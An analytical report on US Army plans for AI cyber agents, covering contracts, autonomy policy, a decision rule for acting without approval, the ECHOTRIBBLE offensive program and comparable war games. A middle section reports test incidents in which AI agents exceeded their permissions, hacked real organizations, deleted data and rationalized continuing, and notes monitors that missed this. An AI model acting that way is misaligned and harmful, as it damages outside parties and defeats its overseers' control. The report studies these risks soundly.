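The announcement came in the last week of October. Harper reported that the pilot had a combined value of $2.6 million but did not say how much went to AWS and how much to WWT. AWS had advised the Army as a participant in the exercise. WWT is not among the twelve participants that Axios named, but it could be one of the two that asked for anonymity.

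The public knows a little more about WWT's part than about AWS's. Keith Linenberger, an area vice president at WWT, wrote on LinkedIn that the company was working with a partner called Crogl to connect AI agents to the data and tools that cyber teams already use. He called it a prototype and said WWT was doing similar work for the Air Force. This fits Pugh's request in April for existing technology that the Army could adapt. Neither AWS nor WWT immediately answered Harper's questions.

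In the Army's announcement, officials write "SI", short for superintelligence, where most people would write "AI". Superintelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, so the term does not mean that the two companies are supplying something more advanced than other AI agents.

By October, the Army had decided that Army Cyber Command would run the new system through Task Force Secure, a unit led by a lieutenant colonel. The Army had not reported delivering any of the tools by then.

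### The timetable

Two days after the exercise, officials said the Army would quickly buy some existing AI tools and send them to two cyber defense units for testing. The Army had set aside money for this in advance. Breaking Defense clearly describes these as units of people, but Axios quoted officials as planning to test "two potential units" of AI tools, which could also mean two products.

The published accounts of the schedule differ too. The U.S. Army wrote in its May release that it intended to pilot promising tools "within 30 to 90 days" and give them to operational units soon afterward. Axios wrote that Army Cyber Command would test tools in its own laboratory before formal procurement, perhaps in cycles of 30 to 90 days. The 90 days is most naturally a deadline for starting a pilot in the Army's account, but in Axios's it is the length of a test that could start at any time.

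| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | The exercise takes place | 0 |
| 26 July | The 90 days end, if they began with the exercise | 90 |
| 20 August | The Army asks companies for proposals | 115 |
| 27 August | The deadline for proposals passes | 122 |
| 12 October | Pugh says the Army has picked two companies | 168 |
| 26–28 October | The Army names AWS and WWT | 182–184 |

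If the 90 days began with the exercise, Project Griffin missed the deadline by a wide margin, because the Army had not yet asked for proposals when they ended. If 90 days is the length of a test, it is too early to judge, because a test that began with the announcement in late October would end in late January 2027.

The Army chose two winners fairly quickly, 53 days after issuing its request, but it had taken 115 days after the exercise to issue that request. In that time, Pugh's office had to choose three projects from about 20 ideas, and the Army had to decide what to ask for. Pugh had hoped to save time by not writing new requirements from scratch, but the Army still needed a fairly detailed description of IRON before companies could compete to supply it.

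Six months is short for military purchasing, which often takes years, but AI development moves faster. OpenAI released the cyber version of GPT-5.5 ten days after the exercise and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, before companies could submit a proposal.

The October reports cover only the choice of companies, and neither the Army nor the two companies seem to have reported a delivery since. The Army may have tested other tools in its laboratory without announcing it. Project Gatekeeper, in which the Army plans to use OpenAI's models, is separate from ARDS.

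### Task Force Lexington

In August Eubank revealed that Army Cyber Command had set up Task Force Lexington in April to build AI agents. A lieutenant colonel led the team of eight to ten civilians and service members. Members of the command can bring the team anything from a routine report to a simulated attack on the Army's own systems, as DefenseScoop reported.

The team gives each agent the job of a particular cyber specialist, such as a data engineer, who prepares information for others to use, or a host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* describes how the team trains them. Each agent has a job qualification record, as a soldier would, and must meet the same standard as a person in that job. The team then gives the agent a mission while a human watches. If it makes a mistake,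 the team teaches it the right method and it "retrains itself", in Eubank's words.

Eubank did not explain what this retraining involves. Developers can train an AI model on new examples, or leave the model unchanged and improve its instructions and tools. The team also builds "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools, so it may mostly be taking the second approach, which is cheaper and quicker.

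By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", apparently groups of agents that each do part of a cyber team's work, and an agentic red team. DefenseScoop reported that agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day. In October Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams defend military networks and are normally made up of people. He did not say how many of the agents were already working on the Army's network.

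Eubank also said that so far none of the agents had "strayed." He credited the command's tight restrictions, which it relaxes gradually as the agents learn. The task force was sharing its tools with other military cyber organizations, including the Pentagon's cyber defense command.

#### How much faster are the agents?

Eubank said the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitated how people work. In October, he also said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. His remarks appear in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026).

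Six months is about 90 times as long as two days, but the officer may have had other duties. If the officer spent only a tenth of that time on the task, the agent would have been about nine times as fast. Eubank did not say what the task was, how often an agent had repeated the result or how many errors people had to correct afterward. Human teams also checked in with the agents every day, and he did not say whether the two days included their time.

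AI agents can go through large amounts of data much faster than people, so a big gain is plausible. The example is less informative about defense during an attack, when an agent has to decide in seconds whether to cut off a machine, because a six-month analysis presumably didn't require such quick decisions.

#### Did the exercise lead to the task force?

Although the task force and the exercise both date from April, DefenseScoop traces the idea for the task force to a separate trip to the West Coast. Members of the command talked there with people Eubank described only as "really smart folks" and came back convinced that the command should form a small group to work only on AI. In an earlier speech, Eubank had mentioned a visit to the Pentagon's innovation hub in California.

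Even before the exercise, the command had a reason to build agents. The Pentagon launched an AI Acceleration Strategy in January, and the command took this as an order to bring AI into its daily work, according to *Speed as a Weapon*, an article from DVIDS, the military's media service. If the command set up the task force before 27 April, the exercise cannot have prompted it. The exercise may still have influenced the team's later work, since Eubank took part in it and the team works for him.

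The task force had agents on the network before the Army had named its Griffin contractors, but that doesn't mean building tools is always faster than buying them. The task force's agents work in specialist roles under close supervision, whereas IRON has to send commands to security tools across the Army, with automatic records and a way to reverse mistakes. A small team can also start with whatever works, without running a fair competition between a hundred companies.

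#### A separate program for attacks

The exercise and Project ARDS are about defense, but Army Cyber Command is also seeking AI agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that the command sent to potential contractors about a program code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, which is not one of the three ARDS projects. Its agents would move through an opponent's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, for example by disabling them temporarily or completely. The documents describe the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

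### Money for the next stage

In August Pugh told Breaking Defense that the Army's AI for cyber operations now needed "dedicated funding". He expected it to be a budget priority for at least the next fiscal year, and thought some of the money might come from outside the Army because the services often share such tools.

He argued that Army Cyber Command cannot pay for AI work from its operating budget alone. Congress generally budgets for running military organizations separately from developing and buying new systems. A command that spent its operating money on AI tokens would also have less for training and maintenance. US Cyber Command already had dedicated money for AI in 2026.

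The $2.6 million for Griffin seems to be the only amount the Army has announced for Project ARDS. It is enough for a prototype, but judging by the token calculation above, a system for the whole Army could cost far more to run. A successful pilot could therefore end without a permanent system if nobody has budgeted for one. Pugh can press for the money, but Congress has to approve it.

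## How much should AI agents be allowed to do without a human?

The Army has not published a policy on this. In October 2026 Lt. Gen. Eubank said that people were still supervising everything Army Cyber Command's agents did, though the command was gradually giving the agents more freedom. None of the officials who have spoken publicly wants agents to run unsupervised, but they set different conditions for letting an agent act before a person approves the action.

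Waiting for a person is more harmful in war, but so are an agent's mistakes, so war alone is not enough reason to let agents act on their own.

### The risk acceptance continuum

Eubank told reporters that his command's main lesson from the exercise was the need to "determine risk acceptance" for AI agents. According to Breaking Defense, he had told his team to work out what a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like. He seems to have meant a scale that runs from a person approving everything an agent does to the agent acting by itself, with the commander accepting that it will sometimes be wrong.

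Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should "vary based on the situation we're in". If the Army faced a flood of attacks during a conflict, he said, it might have "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". He left the question open, and the exercise did not produce a definite answer.

The Army does not appear to have published the continuum since. It may have an internal version, and it would have a good reason to keep the details secret. An adversary who knew the threshold at which the agents start cutting off machines on their own could stay just below it, or trigger it on purpose. But the Army could publish the general principles without giving the exact thresholds.

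The Army also asked for adjustable thresholds in IRON, the system it is buying under Project Griffin, so it could choose the companies before it settled the policy on what AI agents may do without a human.

### What commanders have said

People who work on autonomous systems usually distinguish three arrangements:

- With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action before the system takes it.
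- With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene.

Eubank wants to get to a place "where we're not limited by human speed anymore". An agent that only advises an analyst may save some work, but the response still has to wait for approval. He therefore asked where AI should have autonomy in cyber defense, but did not name any action an agent should be free to take.

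Brig. Gen. Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Axios that spring, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool." He also said that the point of the military is partly to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous", so he was not being cautious about AI in general. His command was testing several levels of oversight, and ruling out human-out-of-the-loop tools would still allow agents that act without waiting for approval while a person watches.

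Lt. Gen. Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command, was stricter in September. He said that nobody would release an agent on a network he was responsible for without knowing what it was doing. According to DefenseScoop, he was concerned that an agent might change a setting in a way he did not understand and cut off an infantryman in combat whose radio depends on that network. He called that "an unacceptable risk". He also expects operators to be able to code and to understand how data moves through a network.

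Stanton wants more automation and said static defenses will not work against AI. He suggested using digital twins, which are working copies of a network, to find out what an agent might break before anyone deploys it. But a twin is only as accurate as the records used to build it, and the Army's old and mixed networks would be hard to copy.

Eubank and Stanton could probably agree on many cases, because Stanton's condition is about what the operators know, and he did not say that a person must approve every action. An operator who understands an agent well may have good reason to let it block an address by itself. If operators approve an agent's suggestions without understanding them, their approval causes delay and adds little safety.

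### Current practice

"All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," Eubank said on 12 October, Ceder reported. Soldiers and civilians watch an agent perform a routine task, and a governance board inside Army Cyber Command then decides whether the agent may do that task unsupervised.

Eubank may have been using "in the loop" loosely, because the human teams checked in with the agents daily, which is different from approving each action. An agent could do a lot between check-ins. The published accounts do not specify which actions needed advance approval, or whether the board had yet let any agent work alone.

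The command treats a new agent like a new human operator. Eubank said the agents are "basic", so "they're only allowed to do so much". The command bases the restrictions on what it has learned from supervising people, and it plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to DefenseScoop.

This is a sensible way to start, but an agent's record is harder to interpret than a person's. A new analyst who handles a few hundred routine alerts well has probably also learned when to ask for help. An agent might handle the same alerts perfectly and then do something bizarre when an attacker tries a new method. All copies of an agent are also likely to share its weaknesses, while one analyst's bad habit usually doesn't spread to others.

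A clean record may also be too short. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. At a thousand tasks a day, it would make about ten. Eubank has not said how many tasks his agents have completed. The command would have to start a new record whenever it changed the underlying model, because the new model might make different mistakes.

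### When should an agent act at once?

Suppose an agent sees signs of an attack on a machine. It can disconnect the machine now or wait for a person to decide. The choice depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the attack is real.
- *D* is the cost of delay, meaning the harm a real intruder does while the person is deciding.
- *F* is the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm from disconnecting a healthy machine.

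Assume for now that the person always makes the right decision in the end. If the agent acts at once, it does harm only when the attack is not real, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it waits, there is harm only when the attack is real, so the average cost is *p* × *D*. The agent should therefore act at once if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

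The table applies this rule to three invented cases. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the units do not matter.

| Case | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of delay (*D*) | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office laptop in peacetime | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| A server that relays messages in combat, with an intruder who is moving slowly | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| The same server, with an intruder who is about to disable the whole network | 20 | 100 | 0.17 |

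In the second case, the war makes a false alarm 20 times as harmful as it was for the laptop, while delay does the same harm as before. The agent now needs to be 83% sure instead of 20%. In the third case, delay is 25 times as harmful as it was for the laptop, and the threshold falls to slightly below the peacetime 20%.

So the answer to Pugh's question depends on the machine and the attack. War strengthens the case for autonomy only where it multiplies the harm from delay by more than it multiplies the harm from a false alarm. Stanton's infantryman resembles the second case, and the salvos in the exercise's scenario were meant to resemble the third. A continuum with one setting for peace and another for war would be wrong for some of these cases.

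#### What else changes the threshold

War could also affect *p*. In the earlier example of false alarms, 100 of 100,000 alerts were real and a good detector's flags were right only 9% of the time, which is too low for any of the three cases. If an enemy launched so many attacks that 1,000 of the 100,000 alerts were real, the same detector's flags would be right about half the time. That would be enough for the first and third cases but not the second. But the detector might do worse against wartime attacks it had never seen.

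The Army can also reduce the harm from delays and false alarms. If a person takes 15 minutes to decide and the harm grows steadily, cutting this to one minute would reduce the harm from delay in the third case from 100 to about 7. The threshold would rise from 0.17 to 0.75. Putting more officers on the night shift could therefore replace some autonomy, at least until the attacks outnumbered the officers. Using actions that are easy to undo would lower the threshold, because false alarms would do less harm. If a temporary block reduced the harm from a false alarm in the second case from 20 to 5, the threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.56.

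The rule so far doesn't account for human mistakes. Suppose that in the second case a tired officer wrongly dismisses one real attack in ten, and each dismissed attack does 100 units of harm. That adds an average of 10 units to the harm from waiting when an attack is real, which lowers the threshold to 0.59.

The rule's most serious weakness is that it treats each alert separately. An agent that mistakes one healthy server for an infected one may make the same mistake about every similar server. Losing ten message relays at once could be far worse than losing one relay on ten different days, when the other relays would normally take over its work. Limiting how many machines an agent may disconnect before a person has to step in would reduce this risk.

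Commanders also have to estimate all three quantities, and nobody may know what depends on a 20-year-old server until it goes offline. This is a good argument for Stanton's position, because operators who do not understand the network cannot estimate how much disruption a false alarm would cause.

### Agents that exceeded their limits

The calculation assumes that an agent stays within its permissions, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and other organizations during tests in 2026 exceeded theirs.

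#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to complete a test of their hacking skills. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). They also got into accounts at other services and into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

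OpenAI had a chance to stop this on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways the company had not intended.

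OpenAI paused some of its work on new models and delayed the release of Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth that the search had missed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the testing partner was Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the tests connected to the internet, although Claude was told in its instructions that it had no access.

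In the worst case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real, but it kept going in most reruns from that part of the test.

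At first Anthropic described these as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But after a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers altered the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

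Anthropic also gave reasons not to overstate the danger. The models were trying to finish the exercises they had been given, did not hide what they had done and did not cooperate with other agents. The company had turned off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests. It thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

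Anthropic has since added tests and tighter monitoring, and it agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. Correcting the connection error would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

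#### What this means for the Army

Anthropic's point about ordinary use is somewhat reassuring about IRON, because IRON's task is to protect the Army's own machines. The Army's auditing and red-team agents more closely resemble the tests that went wrong, because their job is to break into systems. Anthropic's instructions had not specified which systems were off limits. The Army could specify them, but it would be safer to also block the agents' access to those systems, so that safety does not depend on how an agent interprets an instruction.

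Putting a person in charge may not be enough either. OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behavior reliably. An officer with two minutes to approve an agent's proposal will rely heavily on the agent's explanation, and could be misled in the same way.

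Eubank's statement that none of his agents had strayed is encouraging, but its reliability depends on how thoroughly the command has checked. Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four. The company then ran a much wider search of about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, expects more such incidents. He argued in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that safety increasingly depends on what authority an agent has and "which actions require approval". A risk acceptance continuum would have to cover much the same points.

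### Which rules apply

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover cyber agents. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the Department of Defense's 2023 version explicitly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted the exclusion when the revision appeared. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had already excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

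The exclusion applies to both defensive and offensive tools. An agent that disables an enemy's computers does not have to meet the directive's requirements, even though the directive otherwise covers non-lethal and non-physical force.

The law of war still forbids attacks on civilians and civilian property, whatever the weapon. When Axios asked about the risk that AI might attack civilian systems, Novotny said existing military rules cover it. "We know going in about hospitals, schools and so on," he said. The command then tests whether the model behaves as intended.

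Those rules limit what a commander may attack, but they don't specify how reliable an agent must be before it can choose a target alone, or how a person should supervise thousands of decisions an hour. Novotny's approach depends on tests that predict what a model will do in the field, and Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

The law of war is even less useful as a guide to defense, because an agent that disconnects one of the Army's own laptops has not attacked anyone. The main limit is the authority of whoever is responsible for the network, which is why commanders such as Stanton can set their own conditions. The unpublished continuum also matters more here, since no general Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons covers such actions.

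### ECHOTRIBBLE

Officials said the April exercise was only about defense. Army Cyber Command was meanwhile planning ECHOTRIBBLE, a program for AI agents that would mostly attack. No published source connects the program to the exercise. Amazon Web Services took part in the exercise and in a June ECHOTRIBBLE event for potential contractors, but a company that sells so much to the military could easily attend both for unrelated reasons.

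Some of the material was already public when Biddle reported on the program in The Intercept on 19 October. The command's technology center runs the program with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a nonprofit that has posted slides and summaries on its website.

In one example in the slides, the software starts with a single laptop, searches its network for other machines, such as an iPad or a Windows PC, and builds a version of itself to suit each one. CFIC's page says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. It also has to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

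Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) relays more details from The Intercept's report. The Army could set "predefined triggers" that determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would send few messages back to avoid detection, and would in effect destroy themselves after finishing.

This design makes supervision difficult because nobody can approve an agent's next step, or stop it, while it is inside a network with no outside connection. People would have to make their decisions before releasing it. If the agent erased itself, the Army might also have trouble finding out what it had done. IRON, by contrast, must have a kill switch and keep a complete record.

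Such a tool seems to conflict with Novotny's promise never to release one without a human in the loop, unless setting the triggers beforehand counts as being in the loop. Eubank's statement that all work was "human-in-the-loop" does not contradict the plan, since he was describing agents already in use.

Under the threshold rule, the case for autonomy is also weaker in attack. An attacker can often choose when to act, so waiting an hour for approval may do little harm, while a mistake could harm civilians and be impossible to undo. The exception is a target the agent can reach only by losing contact, because requiring approval would then mean giving up the attack.

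#### The critics

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told The Intercept that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous". He said AI systems have already knowingly attacked the wrong targets. Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably oppose the program even with good safeguards. But the Opus 4.7 incident partly supports his claim about wrong targets. The model had identified its target as a real company but mistook it for part of the exercise.

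Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, was more concerned with how an agent would reach its target. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked. An adversary might run its attack through a hacked American water utility, and an agent tracing the attack could disable the utility too. Many small organizations have no security staff who could notice or repair the damage.

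William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the military, said current AI lacks the broad knowledge of the world that soldiers use to recognize when an action is a bad idea. He said a powerful system may pursue its goal in ways its operators never intended if it doesn't have well-built software around it.

An attacking agent that worked only on a known military network, with a fixed list of devices it could touch, would avoid much of what Anderson described. The Army may be planning such limits, but it did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. The Pentagon's AI office, which might be expected to help with safeguards, told government auditors that it had filled only three of the ten positions on its responsible AI team, Bot Mutiny reported.

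#### How far the program has got

ECHOTRIBBLE had already moved past the "whitepaper phase" when *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) described it as still there. Companies had submitted 65 white papers (short written proposals). Five companies presented their ideas to an assessment team between 6 and 8 October, and the team picked one, which CFIC has not named. A contract was still to follow.

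The June slides listed a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That date looks unrealistic for a company selected in October, because six months from selection would be early April 2027. There was no public sign of a prototype by early December.

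## How much can such an exercise show, and whose interests shaped it?

AI TTX 2.0 could give the Army ideas, expose gaps in its policies and put its officers in touch with people in industry. It could not show whether an adversary's AI would outpace the Army's defenders, because the organizers had built that assumption into the scenario.

The executives who gave the advice work for companies that sell technology to the military, and one of those companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), later won an Army award. The published accounts neither show nor rule out that attending the exercise helped AWS win.

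### Discussions, games and live tests

People can use several methods to examine whether the Army could cut off an intruder on a supply clerk's laptop within five minutes, and each method is likely to produce different findings.

In a seminar such as AI TTX 2.0, an executive might say that existing software can isolate a laptop in seconds. A colonel might then ask who would approve this at 2 a.m., and another officer might admit that nobody on the night shift has the authority. That discovery is useful and takes little more than the participants' time. But the seminar doesn't test the executive's claim about the software or show how an intruder would react to losing access to the laptop.

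In a game with an opposing team, someone plays the intruder and can respond to the defenders. If the defenders isolate a laptop, for example, the intruder might switch to a repair contractor's account, and the defenders would learn that they don't control the contractor's network. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University ran a game about a Taiwan crisis in 2026, mainly so that graduate students could test what they had learned under the kind of stress policymakers face. The organizers also wanted to see how a plausible enemy plan held up against active opposition, and hoped to find "unknown unknowns", factors that academic analysis usually overlooks. But in such games a rule or an umpire usually decides whether an attack works, so the outcome is only as realistic as the rule or the umpire's judgment.

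In a live test, people or AI agents attack and defend actual computers, usually on a practice network, so a command to isolate a laptop might fail because the laptop's security program is out of date, or it might take eleven minutes. Balikatan, an annual exercise of US and Philippine forces, had a hands-on cyber component in 2026. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, an American training program linked the coalition's networks and supplied a realistic adversary. The Government of Canada's *CAFCYBERCOM on the cyber front lines at Exercise BALIKATAN 41-26* (2026) describes a Canadian sailor working with French and Philippine partners to protect computer networks and industrial control systems, such as those for water and power. They spent their days scanning networks for vulnerabilities and threats.

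Live tests have their own weaknesses. The practice network may be simpler than the real one, and the testers may leave out something important, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested OpenAI's models on a network without a security team.

Testers also need to repeat a test many times. Suppose that agents acting without approval stop 8 of 10 attacks, while agents that wait for approval stop 5 of 10. If the need for approval made no difference, chance would still put at least 8 of the 13 stopped attacks in the first group about 17% of the time. With 40 attacks in each group and the same success rates, that probability falls below 1%.

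The Army held one discussion, which might have gone quite differently with other participants. While an AI agent can easily repeat an attack, the Army can hardly gather 14 senior executives dozens of times.

### What the organizers assumed

The organizers assumed an adversary that acts faster than humans can, so the participants' discussion of how to respond could not confirm that such an adversary exists. That evidence has to come from tests and real attacks, and so far it is mixed.

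The premise that attacks move faster than people can respond also more or less forced the participants to recommend automation, because any defense that waits for a person would then fail. With a slower adversary, they might have talked more about replacing old equipment or adding officers to the night shift.

Eubank's main lesson, that his command has to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents, is a reasonable response to the scenario. But the exercise is not evidence that the Army needs autonomous agents. To test that, the Army would have to run the same attacks against defenses with different amounts of autonomy and count both the successful intrusions and the healthy machines that the agents cut off.

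#### The most dangerous case and the most likely one

Breaking Defense reported that the Army deliberately chose a dire scenario. A military has good reason to do this because it has to be ready for the worst, but the choice of scenario affects which problems participants notice.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2024), a Washington think tank, complained that exercises about Taiwan concentrate on an invasion or a blockade, which planners call the "most dangerous" scenarios. It held a tabletop exercise with the Taiwan Academy of Banking and Finance on the scenario it considered "most likely", in which China combines economic pressure, cyberattacks and limited military moves to wear Taiwan down without open combat. The exercise could not confirm that this scenario is the most likely.

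The Army's scenario is closer to the dangerous end, because the crisis had already become a cyber war against US military networks. The Army has not named the adversary, but many exercises about an Indo-Pacific crisis involve China and Taiwan. US spy agencies judged earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. A crisis could still escalate without anyone planning it. The year in the scenario is probably just a convenient date for planning, so it is little guide to when a war might happen.

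#### What outsiders can check

Most public information about AI TTX 2.0 comes from the Army's press release, a briefing for reporters two days after the exercise, and talks that Pugh and Eubank gave in the following months. These sources cover the premise and the officials' conclusions but include very little of the discussion that led from one to the other, so it is hard to tell which company suggested what, or whether anybody disagreed.

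Organizers sometimes publish an after-action report on what they learned from an exercise. One example, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, covers a tabletop exercise with people from government and industry. They considered how badly a foreign state with sophisticated cyber abilities could disrupt critical infrastructure if it faced few constraints. The report bases its recommendations on findings from the exercise, so readers can judge whether the findings support them.

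The Army has good reasons to keep some of the discussion private. Executives may not want competitors or customers to know about their failures, and a list of the Army's weaknesses would help an attacker. The Army could still publish a general summary of the arguments for and against giving agents more autonomy.

### Two exercises with other designs

The federal government had held a tabletop exercise with AI companies before, and a think tank held a more elaborate game with members of Congress in July 2026. The table compares both with the Army's exercise.

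| Exercise | Participants | Opposing side | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TTX 2.0, April 2026 | 14 executives, with military officers and officials | None | A press release, officials' remarks and Project ARDS |
| CISA's first AI tabletop, 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry | None reported | A playbook for cooperation |
| CSIS game, July 2026 | Members of Congress and their staff | An AI agent | An account of each move, with recommendations |

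#### CISA's AI incident exercise

In 2024, CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, gathered experts at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies, led it. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents. At least four of the participating companies, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks, later took part in AI TTX 2.0.

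The subject was different, however. In CISA's scenario the victim of the cyberattack used AI, while in the Army's scenario the attacker did.

CISA also set out to produce a playbook explaining how government and companies should work together after an attack on an AI system. The participants practiced sharing information and coordinating a response. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, CISA's Clayton Romans said the session helped the agency learn whom to contact at the companies and the companies learn whom to contact in government. CISA planned a second exercise with companies that bring AI into critical infrastructure. It published the playbook in January 2025, slightly later than intended.

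A discussion is a good way to test a plan like this. If no participant knows whom to call, the plan has a gap, whatever the scenario. But the Army wanted to know which technology and policies would work against an attack, which is harder to learn this way because a discussion can only suggest things to try.

CISA did not disclose the scenario for its tabletop exercise, which Axios described as standard practice for tabletops. The Army disclosed more about its scenario, but CISA's playbook gives outsiders something more concrete to evaluate.

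#### Congress against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a game in which members of the House committees on homeland security and China played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the game was about what it would mean for the United States if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

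The game's scenario began in the summer of 2027, with a huge Chinese military exercise that in effect quarantined Taiwan. China was also preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks that the US military would need to send forces. According to Defense One, the players had to decide which networks to protect first and how closely to work with the private companies that run them. They also had to consider whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

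CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains the rules. Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five had to do with AI, such as the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The game had three moves:

1. The US team spread its defenses across both kinds of target. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.
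2. The US team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, port terminals and government customers.
3. The US team kept defending many targets. Red Kraken turned to undefended AI software and tried to corrupt the data it uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

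The players therefore faced an opponent that adapted to them, whereas the executives at the Pentagon had only imagined one. CSIS concluded that the agent had made the game more realistic and had shown how well such an agent can mimic Beijing.

But the rules explain part of Red Kraken's success. Suppose each side had 20 tokens, a number made up for this example. To win all ten targets, the attacker would need 20 tokens to match the defenders and 30 more to exceed them by three on every target, for a total of 50. That is an average of five per target, so the four least defended targets never require more than 20 in total. An attacker who sees how the defenders distributed their tokens can therefore always win at least four targets. Red Kraken responded to the US team's choices, and any careful human player with the same advantage could also have found openings.

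The agent's choice of targets is more interesting, but it is not independent evidence about China's plans. CSIS noted that the attack on the ports resembled the work of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, but an agent trained on past Chinese operations should produce such resemblances. CSIS had also given the agent studies of cyber strategy, including some of its own, so the agent's choices may reflect CSIS's ideas. Nobody could compare its moves with what Chinese leaders would have done.

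The game may not have changed many minds. Before it began, Rep. Michael McCaul told the other players that cyber "is always going to be a leader in any kinetic war." *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) quotes him expressing much the same view, calling the game an important exercise for considering cyber as a "frontline domain of kinetic warfare." He also said the private sector had already briefed the committees extensively on AI and security.

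Still, CSIS published the rules and described each move, so outsiders can see how it reached its conclusions and challenge them. They cannot do this nearly as well with AI TTX 2.0.

### Targets outside the Army's networks

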